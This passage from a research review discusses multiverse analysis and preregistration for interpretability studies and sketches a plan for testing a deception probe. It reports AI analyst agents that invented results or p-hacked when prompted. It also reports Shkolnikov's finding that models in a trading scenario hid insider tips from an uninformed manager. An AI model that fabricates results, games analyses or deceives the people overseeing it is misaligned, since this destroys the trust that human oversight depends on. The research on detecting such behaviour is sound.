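Some options may also answer different questions. Comprehensiveness measures whether the circuit is necessary, and sufficiency measures whether it is enough by itself. If a model has two interchangeable routes, either is enough, so neither may be necessary. Different replacement activations also test different things. Del Giudice and Gangestad would not put options like these in a single multiverse, because the analyses estimate different things and there is no reason to expect the same answer. They would combine options only where there is good reason to think them equivalent, and treat uncertain cases as exploratory. The random sample of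 prompts is one of the few choices in Mahale's grid where the options are clearly equivalent, and it made almost no difference.

Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar dispute in political science. A multiverse analysis had found wide variation in results. When a critic specified the research question precisely, many of the models no longer made sense for that question, and those models had produced much of the variation.

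Whether this objection succeeds depends on the purpose of the multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues think a multiverse works better as a criticism of loose practice than as a way to find the right answer. If researchers write "the circuit for this task" without saying which question they mean, the choice of question is one of their degrees of freedom, and the multiverse can fairly include it. Mahale's 0.73 is a reasonable measure of how much such a phrase leaves open, but a poor measure of how uncertain researchers would be after agreeing on the question.

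*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can still add or omit specifications selectively in a multiverse analysis, and proposes asking independent raters which ones are defensible. Linde and colleagues recommend running a small set of the most important combinations and preregistering that set, because deciding which are important is another degree of freedom. For a circuit, raters could judge the options before anyone had seen which layers each one implicated.

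### AI agents as analysts

A researcher can also ask many analysts to make their own choices, as in the study of referees and red cards, instead of running a fixed grid. Such projects take teams of people months or years, but AI agents can repeat an analysis thousands of times. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used AI agents to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report. Another AI system read the full record of each analysis and rejected a third of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

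The approved analyses still disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The quantity to be estimated had been fixed in advance, so this spread came from the remaining choices, such as which variables to control for and which years of the survey to combine.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, ranging from saying that the hypothesis was implausible to encouraging a search for supporting results, as in p-hacking. Between these extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of analyses under the strongest encouragement and 23% under neutral instructions, but even among approved analyses, the instructions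 changed how often agents supported the hypothesis. A researcher could therefore generate many apparently independent analyses that all favor the same conclusion. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer outright errors. They would not necessarily agree more, since competent human teams in many-analyst projects also disagreed. Agents built on the same model may also share habits that human teams do not, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

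Someone then has to work out what thousands of agents did. About a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit the categories they had prepared. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to avoid this problem by building the categories from the agents' code and reports. It uses a language model to extract each decision, group equivalent decisions and identify the alternatives, and it flags decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report. A person settles the doubtful cases without seeing how each option affects the result, so they can't reject an option because they dislike its result.

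*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) separates the work more strictly. Its agents reproduce the main estimate of each of 324 papers, then build and run a grid of alternative analyses. One agent fixes the grid before any agent estimates an alternative. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not test the effect of interest, none may read published criticism of the paper, and none checks its own work. An interpretability team could divide its work in the same way, with one agent listing the layers, replacement methods and metrics before another runs anything on the model. Its agents would face choices that the finance agents did not, such as how strongly to intervene on a feature.

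Readers also need a way to take in the results. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a question, showed them analyses by an AI agent, and then asked again. People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result relied on it too much. Those who saw several ended closer to the median of the whole multiverse, although they found the display more demanding. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely thought of specific alternatives. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three, so a paper could put a few specifications beside its main result and the full grid in an appendix. The authors should draw those few at random, because picking them by hand would be another chance to select favorable results.

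## Writing and dating a preregistration for an interpretability study

Researchers who run a multiverse analysis can still draw up the grid after seeing some of the results, unless they have preregistered it. Vaccaro wrote a preregistration template for behavioural experiments with AI agents, in which language models take the place of human participants. The template covers models' outputs but not their internals, so interpretability researchers can use much of it but have to add to it.

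### From behaviour to activations

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template record the exact model version, the text generation settings, and every prompt word for word. They state the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and how they will treat refusals and garbled responses. They disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. If they plan to check a finding across several models or prompts, they list them all beforehand and report every result. They also confirm that data collection has not begun.

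Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows why the lists matter. Its 2,430 specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore choose three models that agree, from 84 possible trios, and report consistent, human-like anchoring. Readers would take the agreement as a sign of robustness. The simulation shows what selective reporting could produce but doesn't measure how often it happens, and Vaccaro draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

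The fields for the model version, prompts, pilot work, exclusions and decision rule carry over to work on activations with little change. Researchers would have to add the layer, the token positions, and the rule for choosing both. If they use a probe or an SAE, they should specify its training data and random seed. If they intervene on the model, they should state what will replace the original activations. They should also name their controls, such as a network with random weights.

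A preregistration also needs a field for numerical precision. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) measured how much interference each layer creates when researchers merge two fine-tuned versions of a model by adding their weight changes together. The calculation involves subtracting nearly equal numbers. In a common 16-bit format, the measured interference was nearly the same for every pair of tasks. In a 32-bit format, it shrank to between 14% and 23% of its previous size and differed between pairs, because most of the original measurement had been rounding error.

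The statement that data collection has not begun needs different wording, because anyone can produce a public model's activations within minutes of downloading it. Researchers could instead state that nobody on the team has run the planned analysis on the test data.

### The claim and the decision rule

A claim such as "this probe detects deception" is too vague to test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes several things it could mean. A model may write something false because random sampling of the next token produced an answer to which the model gave a lower probability than the truth. It may also give the false answer a higher probability, either by mistake or because the reader does not know the truth and can be misled.

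Shkolnikov tested the last possibility by having two open models play a stock trader who had used inside information. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the trader's manager did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Both figures are averages over differently worded questions, and the wording had a large effect. For Gemma, the difference was 59 points when the questions were phrased positively and 8 points when they were phrased negatively. A plan therefore has to define deception and fix the exact questions.

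The decision rule should assign a verdict to every possible result, including an unclear one. Chen used a rule with three verdicts to test whether the mark-counting shortcut could account for a published gap of 0.03 between the explanation scores of two SAEs. If the shortcut's scores for the two SAEs differed by at least 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, Chen would conclude that the difference was as large as the published gap. If the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero, Chen would treat the scores as equal. Any other result would be "not resolved".

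The difference was −0.028, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.015, so the verdict was "not resolved". Without the rule, a researcher could have reported either a significant difference, because the interval excluded zero, or no important difference, because 0.028 is less than 0.03.

Researchers can test a rule on simulated data before they register it. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, shows why this is worth doing, although the study concerned groups of language-model agents, not the inside of a model. Fukushima predicted that groups would stop settling on wrong answers once a parameter that limits how many messages each agent reads reached 0.435 ± 0.03. The prediction required that fewer than 20% of groups that began with few correct agents reach a wrong consensus. It failed because at least 75% of them did so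 at every value of the parameter up to 1.0.

The main reason was that the wording of the test claims influenced the agents differently from the wording of Fukushima's calibration claims. But the rule was also badly matched to the theory, which describes discussions that continue indefinitely, while the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated the original theory for eight rounds, the threshold moved to 0.63, so the registered test would have rejected the prediction even if the calibration had been right. Running the simulation first would have revealed this.

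### A plan for a deception probe

The following invented plan is short enough to fit on a page or two, but it covers each of these decisions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B can distinguish deceptive answers from truthful ones, and from false answers that mislead nobody. |
| Deceptive answers | The prompt contains a fact, a reason to hide it, and a reader who does not know it. The model denies the fact and rates the denial as more likely than the truth. Asked neutrally in a separate copy of the conversation, it states the fact correctly. |
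| Comparison answers | Truthful: the model has the same reason to hide the fact but admits it. Openly false: the user has asked for a wrong answer, for example to use in a quiz. |
| Model | Instruction-trained version, identified by the hash of its weights; 32-bit arithmetic; the most likely token at every step. |
| Data | Split A: 1,200 answers, 900 to train probes and 300 to choose a layer. Split B: 600 answers. Each has equal numbers of the three types, with one answer per scenario. No prompt template appears in both splits. |
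| Activations | The layer's output, averaged over all tokens of the answer. |
| Metric | Two AUCs: deceptive against truthful, and deceptive against openly false. The score is the lower of the two. |
| Stage 1 | Train one probe at each of layers 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, with a fixed penalty on large weights. Choose the layer with the highest score on the 300 answers, or the earliest if there is a tie. If no layer reaches 0.65, stop, leave split B unused and report a failure. |
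| Stage 2 | Test the chosen probe once on split B. |
| Baselines | A classifier that counts words in the prompt and answer, and the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Both go through the same two stages, without the minimum score. |
| Pass | The 95% intervals for both AUCs lie above 0.70, and the probe's lead over each baseline has a 95% interval above zero. |
| Fail | The interval for either AUC lies entirely below 0.70, or a baseline scores at least as high as the probe. |
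| Unresolved | Any other result. |
| Exclusions | Answers that neither admit nor deny the fact, as judged by a published word list before anyone computes probe scores. If 3,000 attempts do not produce enough answers of each type for split B, the result is unresolved. |
| Pilot history | The team trained 84 probes, covering all 42 layers and two ways of averaging over tokens, on 300 answers that are in neither split. The best score was 0.81. |
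| Changes | If a fault in the code forces a second run on split B, the paper will report both runs. |
| Exploratory | Steering with the probe's direction, results for single tokens, and tests on other models. |

The two AUCs stop the probe from passing merely by detecting false statements. Such a probe would have an AUC of 1 against truthful answers and 0.5 against openly false ones. If the team pooled the two comparison groups, the probe would have an AUC of 0.75 and could pass.

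The probe might detect the type of prompt rather than deception, because prompts that ask for a wrong quiz answer differ from prompts that give a reason to hide something. The word-counting baseline tests for this. If it performs as well as the probe, the claim fails under the plan.

The two stages separate choosing a layer from testing it, so luck in picking the best of six layers can't inflate the score on split B. This protection disappears if the team looks at split B, changes the probe and tests again. If the probe is clearly too weak to reach the minimum score in stage 1, the team leaves split B unused and can keep it for a later study.

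With 200 answers of each type, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.75 extends about 0.05 either side, so a probe needs to score about 0.75 on both comparisons for the intervals to lie above the threshold of 0.70. If the true AUCs were both 0.80, the probe would pass at least 98% of the time. If they were both 0.75, it would pass no more than about half the time, and the team might want more data before registering.

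Even a pass would support only the claim in the first row. The prompts give the model a reason to deceive, so the test can't show that the probe would detect a model that developed such a reason by itself. The team should also not add an instruction to lie if too few answers are deceptive. Shkolnikov found that telling the models how to hide the tip raised their preference for hiding it by 48 and 24 percentage points, compared with giving them only a goal and circumstances that rewarded hiding it. The two kinds of prompt may therefore produce different kinds of deception.

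### Ledgers of predictions

In 2023, a team recorded predictions about a maze-solving network before interpreting it. Written predictions make it harder to believe afterwards that a result was obvious. They restrict the analysis only if they come with a method and a rule for scoring them.

Some papers from 2026 go further and list every registered prediction with its outcome. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied why a small language model learns a grammar rule early in training and later loses it. The model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and at step 925 it was right on 94% of test items. By step 3,500 it was almost always wrong, although the training text had not changed. Li and Sreedhar registered predictions about which rules would survive, what would happen inside the model, and whether editing the training text could destroy or restore a rule.

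| Study | Registered | Outcome | Recorded changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 could not be scored | Dated amendments, including one that added a test after earlier results |
| Zhu | 81 predictions, beginning with a set of 14 | Of the first 14, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 partly held | Seven versions of the main plan, two of them written after the first results |
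| Chen | Four sets of follow-up tests, among others | Mixed, with some verdicts of "not shown" or "not resolved" | A changed setting, and some planned models not run |
| Shkolnikov | Four of five experiments | Mixed, with one follow-up inconclusive | Corrections or deviations in four of the five experiments |

These totals don't measure how good the studies are, because an author can raise the number of passes by registering easy predictions. Zhu gave a confidence with each of the first 14 predictions, which helps readers judge how hard they were. Ten of these confidences were numbers, averaging 60%, so about six of those ten predictions should have held if the confidences were accurate. Five held and another partly held, which is close to that, though ten predictions are too few to say much about Zhu's judgement.

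Li and Sreedhar's overall score of 22 out of 42 does not show that they were better at predicting how rules are destroyed than how they are restored. They made eight scored predictions about destroying a rule by editing the training text. All three for the pronoun rule passed, as did three of the five for the choice between "a" and "an". One of the two failures arose because the "a"/"an" rule weakened after a smaller edit than they had expected. Of their predictions about restoring a rule, four passed and four failed. Both predictions from their theory of how much supporting text a rule needs failed.

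Li and Sreedhar could not score eight of their predictions because of checks they had also registered. In one experiment, the edit to the training text was supposed to destroy only one rule, but it damaged unrelated abilities in two of three training runs. Li and Sreedhar therefore discarded the verdict, although the prediction would otherwise have passed. Authors could also use such checks as an excuse to discard failures, so they have to specify the checks in advance, as Li and Sreedhar did.

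The recorded changes show how plans go wrong. Chen planned to read a model's 20 most likely next tokens at each position, but this failed on 21 of 100 texts in a trial run, so Chen switched to the top 100 before the full run. Shkolnikov's first attempt at a follow-up experiment failed its checks that the models had understood the scenario. Shkolnikov reported it as a failed run, revised the materials and disclosed the changes. After one of these checks failed in another experiment, Shkolnikov also changed the rule that would have suppressed the result, and instead reported the number without treating it as evidence for the hypothesis.

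Shkolnikov did not preregister one experiment, which compared telling a model how to deceive with giving it only a motive. The design existed before data collection, but Shkolnikov settled the analysis rules after collection had begun, and the paper labels the experiment accordingly. Chen also lists the analyses that were not preregistered. Readers of both papers can therefore see which results came from analyses that could have been adjusted to fit the data.

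### What a date proves

A public registry, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, provides the best evidence of when a plan existed, because an independent organisation records when it received the plan and keeps a copy that the author can't secretly change. But some registries let authors keep a plan private, so an author could file several conflicting plans and publish only the one that succeeded.

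Many machine-learning researchers instead use version control software, which records the history of a set of files. The author saves the plan and marks that version with a tag. Each version's identifier is calculated from its contents and from the identifier of the version before it, so changing an old file changes every later identifier. But the dates come from the author's own computer, so an author could rebuild the whole history with false dates before publishing the files. A cryptographic signature on the tag shows whose key signed it, but not when. The tag becomes good evidence of timing once someone else has a copy, such as the operator of a website that logged the upload or a colleague who downloaded the plan before the experiment.

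A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. An author can post the hash publicly while keeping the plan secret. If the author releases the plan a year later, anyone can confirm that it has not changed since the post. A hash stored beside the file proves much less, because the author could edit the file and calculate a new hash. As with private registrations, an author could post hashes of several plans and reveal only one.

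A private log proves nothing about timing to anyone else. It can still help authors remember which ideas came before the results.

Li and Sreedhar used a version-control tag, Zhu kept a numbered series of plans with hashes, and Shkolnikov put the preregistrations in the same repository as the results. All three released these records with their code, and Chen planned to do the same with the preregistration file. Readers can use such records to compare a plan with the finished paper, even without proof of the date. But unless an outside copy exists from before the results, they have to take the author's word that the plan came first.

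### Knowing the result before registering

None of these methods can prove that the results did not already exist. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants cannot know how they will behave. But a researcher studying a public model could train 2,000 probes on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and "confirm" it on Wednesday by repeating Monday's calculation on the same test data. Even a perfect timestamp would not reveal this.

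Vaccaro's field for pilot history relies on researchers being willing to disclose their earlier runs. A researcher can still lie, although a false statement on record is riskier than saying nothing.

Researchers can make the result harder to know before they register a plan. For the deception probe, a second team could write the scenarios for split B and keep them until the first team has registered its plan. Li and Sreedhar did something similar without a second team. They trained three more copies of their model from new random seeds, registered predictions about them, and state that they have not evaluated any of the copies. This would be stronger evidence if someone else held the copies.

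Researchers can go further by preregistering an experiment for an unreleased model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose refining the experiment on current models, registering it with a list of eligible model families, and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The list has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. Researchers also state in advance when they would reject a model, for example if more than half of its answers are unusable, and which model they would use instead.

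Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, language models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The team assumed it had written none, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the other, the models read pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful p-hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

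On the next model, 17 of 23 p-hacks failed in the review task (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 failed in the food task (73%, 95% interval 58% to 84%). The team then followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

In the food task, 27% of p-hacks worked again on the next model, but 25% of all configurations crossed the threshold on that model. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, as one would expect if most of the p-hacks were luck. In the review task, a similar 26% of p-hacks worked again, compared with only 12% of all configurations. Some of the review configurations probably had a real bias that persisted across models, and testing on a new model doesn't protect against that.

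The protocol led to few additional missed discoveries. When the team added real effects to the food data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible release.

Interpretability researchers would probably wait longer, because reading activations requires access to the model's weights, whereas Thomas and colleagues used commercial models through an interface that returns text. A study of SAE features would also need an SAE trained on the new model.

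The plan would have to describe a procedure rather than a finished probe, because a probe trained on one model's activations does not fit another's. Layer numbers don't carry over either. Zhu measured at layers 3, 8, 14, 20 and 25 of a 28-layer model, then repeated the experiments on a second family of models, using layers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 of a 16-layer model to keep roughly the same relative depths. For the deception probe, the team could register six relative depths and the same two-stage rule, then train new probes when the model became available.

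This approach suits claims about a method, such as "probes trained this way detect deception in models of this kind". It can't test a claim about one network, such as which components GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence. If a finding fails on the next model, the original result may have been luck, or the two models may work differently.

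## Whether preregistration improves research, and whether it suits exploratory work

A careful plan is useful only if it changes what researchers do or what readers can learn from the result. The evidence on whether plans do either comes from other fields, mainly psychology and medicine.

### Preregistered studies compared with others

The largest difference appears with registered reports, which a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

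The 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists found. Suppose a share t of the hypotheses they test is true, their tests detect a true effect with probability w (the power), and 5% of tests of false hypotheses give a positive result by chance. The share of positive results is then tw + 0.05(1 − t). If every hypothesis were true, this share would equal w, so even then the ordinary papers would have needed an average power of about 96%, which is rare in psychology. The registered reports' 44% is easier to believe, since with a power of 90% it would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

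The gap between the two groups could have several causes. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, explain that editors cannot reject the finished paper for its results, so the format restricts journals as well as authors. Ordinary preregistration does not restrict journals. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, notes that the format encourages replications, which often fail.

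Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared effect sizes in studies with and without preregistration. They drew 900 effects at random from papers without preregistration and took 93 from all the preregistered papers they could find, including registered reports. The median correlation was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. They attribute the gap to publication bias and questionable research practices, but the two groups of studies also differed in design and subject matter. Experiments made up 47% of the preregistered studies and 20% of the others, while 1% of the preregistered studies involved clinical populations, compared with 23% of the others. Schäfer and Schwarz also found that typical effects differ greatly between designs and between branches of psychology, so these differences, rather than preregistration, may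 explain part of the gap.

One study matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones from the same year on related topics. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, it was the only comparison in psychology before theirs to look at ordinary preregistrations without registered reports. About 68% of results were positive in both groups. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies more often included a power calculation (55% against 23%) and had a larger median sample size (216 against 116).

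Similar shares of positive results don't prove that preregistration had no effect on p-hacking. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted the first result for each registered hypothesis. The other papers had no registered hypotheses, so the researchers counted every result except checks and exploratory tests. These results included minor ones that nobody had much reason to inflate, which may have lowered their share of positive results.

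Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, offers an unusual test of preregistration. If such abilities do not exist, every positive result comes from chance, selection or a faulty experiment. Wiseman and Watt compared 100 hypotheses from a registry at the University of Edinburgh with 204 from unregistered papers in the same journals. Results supported 16% of the registered hypotheses and 46.6% of the others. Sound tests of effects that don't exist should give positive results about 5% of the time, so even the registered studies had too many. Some may have let participants pick up clues through their ordinary senses. Missing results may also have raised the figure, because eight registered studies had not yet reported and researchers had abandoned five more.

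The Edinburgh registry is stricter than most. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to nearly all of them, and publish a version that researchers can't withdraw once testing starts. Wiseman and Watt think this scrutiny may explain why they found a difference when the matched comparison showed none. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Watt co-founded the registry, she and Wiseman coded the studies themselves, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

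Authors chose whether to preregister in all these comparisons, so the results may partly reflect the kind of researcher who preregisters. Compulsory registration reduces this problem because careless researchers have to register too. Maziarz cites a study by Kaplan and Irvin that compared clinical trials from before and after 2000, when registration became mandatory. It found signs of less publication bias afterwards, though other changes in medicine over the same years could have contributed. Wiseman and Watt describe the wider medical evidence as mixed, although registered trials tend to report smaller effects.

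Psychologists still disagree about preregistration. Conway (2026), in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, accepts that it can play a small but important role, yet objects to supporters who would give one preregistered study more weight than 500 others. These comparisons do not justify a ratio like that.

### Plans that researchers do not follow

A plan can't restrict an analysis if the researchers depart from it without telling anyone. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) collects estimates of how often researchers deviate from their preregistered plans.

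| Field | Sample | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 98 studies | 59% |
| Psychology | 27 studies | 93% |
| Neuroscience | 92 articles | 84% |
| Exercise trials in cancer care | 31 trials | 87% |
| Gambling research | 20 studies | 65%, counting only undisclosed deviations |
| Mainly clinical trials | 1,113 trials | 41–75%, counting only changes to outcomes |

Most of these figures combine disclosed and undisclosed deviations, and disclosed deviations do less harm because readers can judge them. But Maziarz reports that only one of the 27 psychology studies disclosed all its deviations, and that about half of the preregistered psychology studies in another sample left out at least one registered hypothesis.

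Vague plans also leave researchers free to choose among analyses. Brodeur and colleagues, whom Maziarz cites, examined 15,992 test statistics from economics and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking.

High rates of deviation still support having plans, because without a plan nobody can count how often researchers changed their minds. They also suggest that deviations will be common in interpretability, where a preregistration is often a file in the researchers' own repository that no outsider has reviewed. The matched comparison gives little reason to think such a file will change the results much. A larger effect is more likely if someone reviews the plan beforehand and compares it with the finished paper.

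### What a plan tells readers

Supporters and critics also disagree about what preregistration is for. Daniël Lakens, one of the psychologists who conducted the comparison of registered reports, argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severely a researcher tested a claim. He takes the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In such a test, a claim would probably fail if it were false.

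Suppose a paper reports a probe that classifies 119 of 200 items correctly. If the researcher trained only that probe, the test was severe, because a useless probe would rarely do this well. If it was the best of 160 independent probes, the test was weak, because at least one of 160 useless probes would do this well about half the time. The accuracy is the same in both cases, so readers need to know how the researcher chose the probe. Lakens accepts that registering a weak test does not make it severe.

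Rubin (2020) replies in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that researchers can give readers what they need without a preregistered plan by explaining their choices, publishing their data and code, and showing whether other reasonable analyses agree. For example, a researcher might control for a variable because it correlates with the outcome in the sample. If the researcher reports this reason, readers know that different data would have led to a different test, and they can halve the significance threshold to allow for both tests. They can also confine the conclusion to the test the researcher ran.

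This works for only some interpretability choices. If a paper describes a probe at layer 20 of a public model, readers know that the other layers exist and can train probes on them, but they can't know about prompts that the researcher tried and deleted. In the deception study by Natarajan and colleagues, the choice of instructions affected the scores far more than the choice of layer, so the choices that matter most may be the ones readers can't detect.

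Rubin also argues that unreported tests matter only if they bear on the claim. On this view, a researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, and claims only that green ones are linked to it, needs no correction for the other 19 tests. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tests 160 useless probes at the 5% level could publish the roughly eight that pass as separate findings. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but readers would see only the probes that passed, and all of those findings would be false.

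In the 2025 paper, Rubin points out that the philosopher Karl Popper defined severity differently. Popper compared the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true with its probability given only the background knowledge b:

severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

Suppose a proposed circuit implies that replacing one activation will make a model answer "Lucy". If this has a 90% chance of happening under the hypothesis and a 1% chance on background knowledge alone, the severity is 90 (0.90/0.01). If a prediction that a probe will beat guessing has a 95% chance under the hypothesis and an 80% chance on background knowledge alone, its severity is only about 1.2. The formula does not depend on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis, so Rubin concludes that preregistration does not help readers assess this kind of severity.

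Interpretability researchers can often make risky predictions because they can intervene on the model, and a striking intervention may persuade readers even if the researcher didn't preregister a plan. But readers still need to know how surprising the result was. If the researcher replaced 200 activations, each with an independent 1% chance of producing "Lucy", there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If the paper described only that one, a likely result would look remarkable.

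Rubin's other objection concerns plans that allow deviations. A researcher may register one statistical test and switch to another when the data violate an assumption. Over many repetitions of the study, different samples would prompt different changes, so nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. Rubin concludes that such a plan does not help readers judge severity. Lakens answers that readers can consider which other analyses were plausible and whether those give the same result.

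Rubin is right that an exact error rate cannot be determined, but readers can still learn from a plan with one explained change, because it rules out most of the analyses the researcher could have chosen. In interpretability, the researcher can usually run both the planned and revised analyses and report the results together.

Maziarz accepts that an ideal plan would make an individual result more credible but doubts that it would help a whole field. Journals reward novelty, and small changes in design can change a result. Researchers who understand this can register a design likely to contradict earlier work, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. The literature could fill with conflicting results even if every team followed its plan. When 20 teams test an effect that does not exist, on average one will get a false positive, and differences between their designs add to the disagreement.

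Maziarz does not measure how often researchers pre-hack, but they could do it in circuit research. Mahale's specifications for GPT-2 small split almost evenly between circuits in early layers and circuits in late ones. Two teams could each register one specification, follow it exactly and publish opposite conclusions. Someone who had already tried the specifications would also know which one to register for the result they wanted. Unlike two separate preregistrations, a multiverse analysis would reveal the disagreement.

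Planning can help researchers even if nobody else reads the plan. Writing a full plan requires them to imagine what the data would look like if they were right. They can then simulate such data and test the analysis on it, which may show that the sample is too small or that the decision rule is unsuitable, as Fukushima's was. Researchers can plan carefully without registering anything, as Rubin points out, but a preregistration form may prompt them to do work they would otherwise skip. The matched comparison in psychology fits this explanation, since the preregistered studies were more than twice as likely to include a power calculation.

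### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried both registered reports and lighter forms of preregistration. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, used registered reports in 2020 and 2021. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) consider registered reports harder to run because organisers have to find qualified reviewers for each proposal, and they designed a protocol that needs no reviewers.

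Machine learning already guards against selection by testing the final model once on data that played no part in building it. Hofman and colleagues argue that researchers can still choose a version of the problem that makes their results look good. In an earlier study of social media, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was close to 100% accurate. But few posts reach ten re-posts, so always predicting "no" would also have been right nearly every time. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could compare the two tasks during training and publish only the more flattering result without misusing the test data.

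Under the protocol, researchers complete one form before training, which defines the problem and the measure of success, and another before the final test. The second form also records any changes to the first. Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six doctoral students, who each had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students could inspect the data beforehand, but only with the outcomes shuffled, so they could see the range of answers without learning which ones went with depression.

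All but one of the students saw value in the protocol. But when the researchers asked them what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Unless they reported this, their final score would have been unreliable. The plan could also hold a student to a worse analysis. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. Rubin warns that preregistration can discourage people from improving an analysis in this way, although the second form is meant to allow for such changes.

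The trial had six participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the protocol makes results more reliable. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, who helped design the protocol, writes that preregistration is still an honour system and that readers should not treat it as a stamp of good science. Hullman also wonders whether teaching readers not to take reported performance at face value would be better.

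Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to be easier on standard benchmarks, where other people have already made many of the choices. Interpretability researchers usually have to make far more of them themselves. A question like "does this model represent deception?" has no agreed dataset, layer or metric, so a plan is harder to write but can restrict more choices. Shuffled data would also be useful here, because a team could check its code on a set of activations whose labels a colleague had shuffled.

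### Interpretability as exploration

One of the six students had previously studied how transformers behave and worried that the protocol would not have suited that project. The student then realised that the project had been exploratory and so would not have needed preregistration. Much interpretability research could be exempt for the same reason.

Researchers often don't know what a network computes until they look, and they have few theories precise enough to predict it. The teams that disagreed about group networks could have registered separate tests for matrices and cosets. Both tests would probably have passed, because the network contains both patterns. But nobody could have registered a test for the structure that reconciled the two accounts until someone had noticed it.

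False leads may also do less harm in interpretability than in psychology, because data are usually plentiful and researchers can test an idea by intervening on the model. If others can check a finding on the same public model within a day, correcting a mistake may take less effort than writing a plan to prevent it.

Vaccaro considers a similar objection, that compulsory preregistration could prevent chance discoveries, and replies that preregistration only requires researchers to label exploratory work as exploratory. They can report a surprising result, then test it in a separate preregistered study. On this view, researchers need a plan only for claims they present as tested.

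Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's work on SAE features shows how exploration and fixed rules can complement each other. They found the self-disclaimer feature through exploration and might otherwise have missed it. Readers might have assumed that such features were common if the later screening by fixed rules had not been done.

Vaccaro's reply answers most of the objection, but it relies on authors to say which of their claims are tests. A claim like "layer 20 represents deception" could come from a search or from a test, and readers may treat it as established either way. Authors also have a reason to avoid the word "exploratory" if reviewers see it as a weakness. Vaccaro suggests that conferences and journals ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not. Authors would then at least have to decide how to describe the work.

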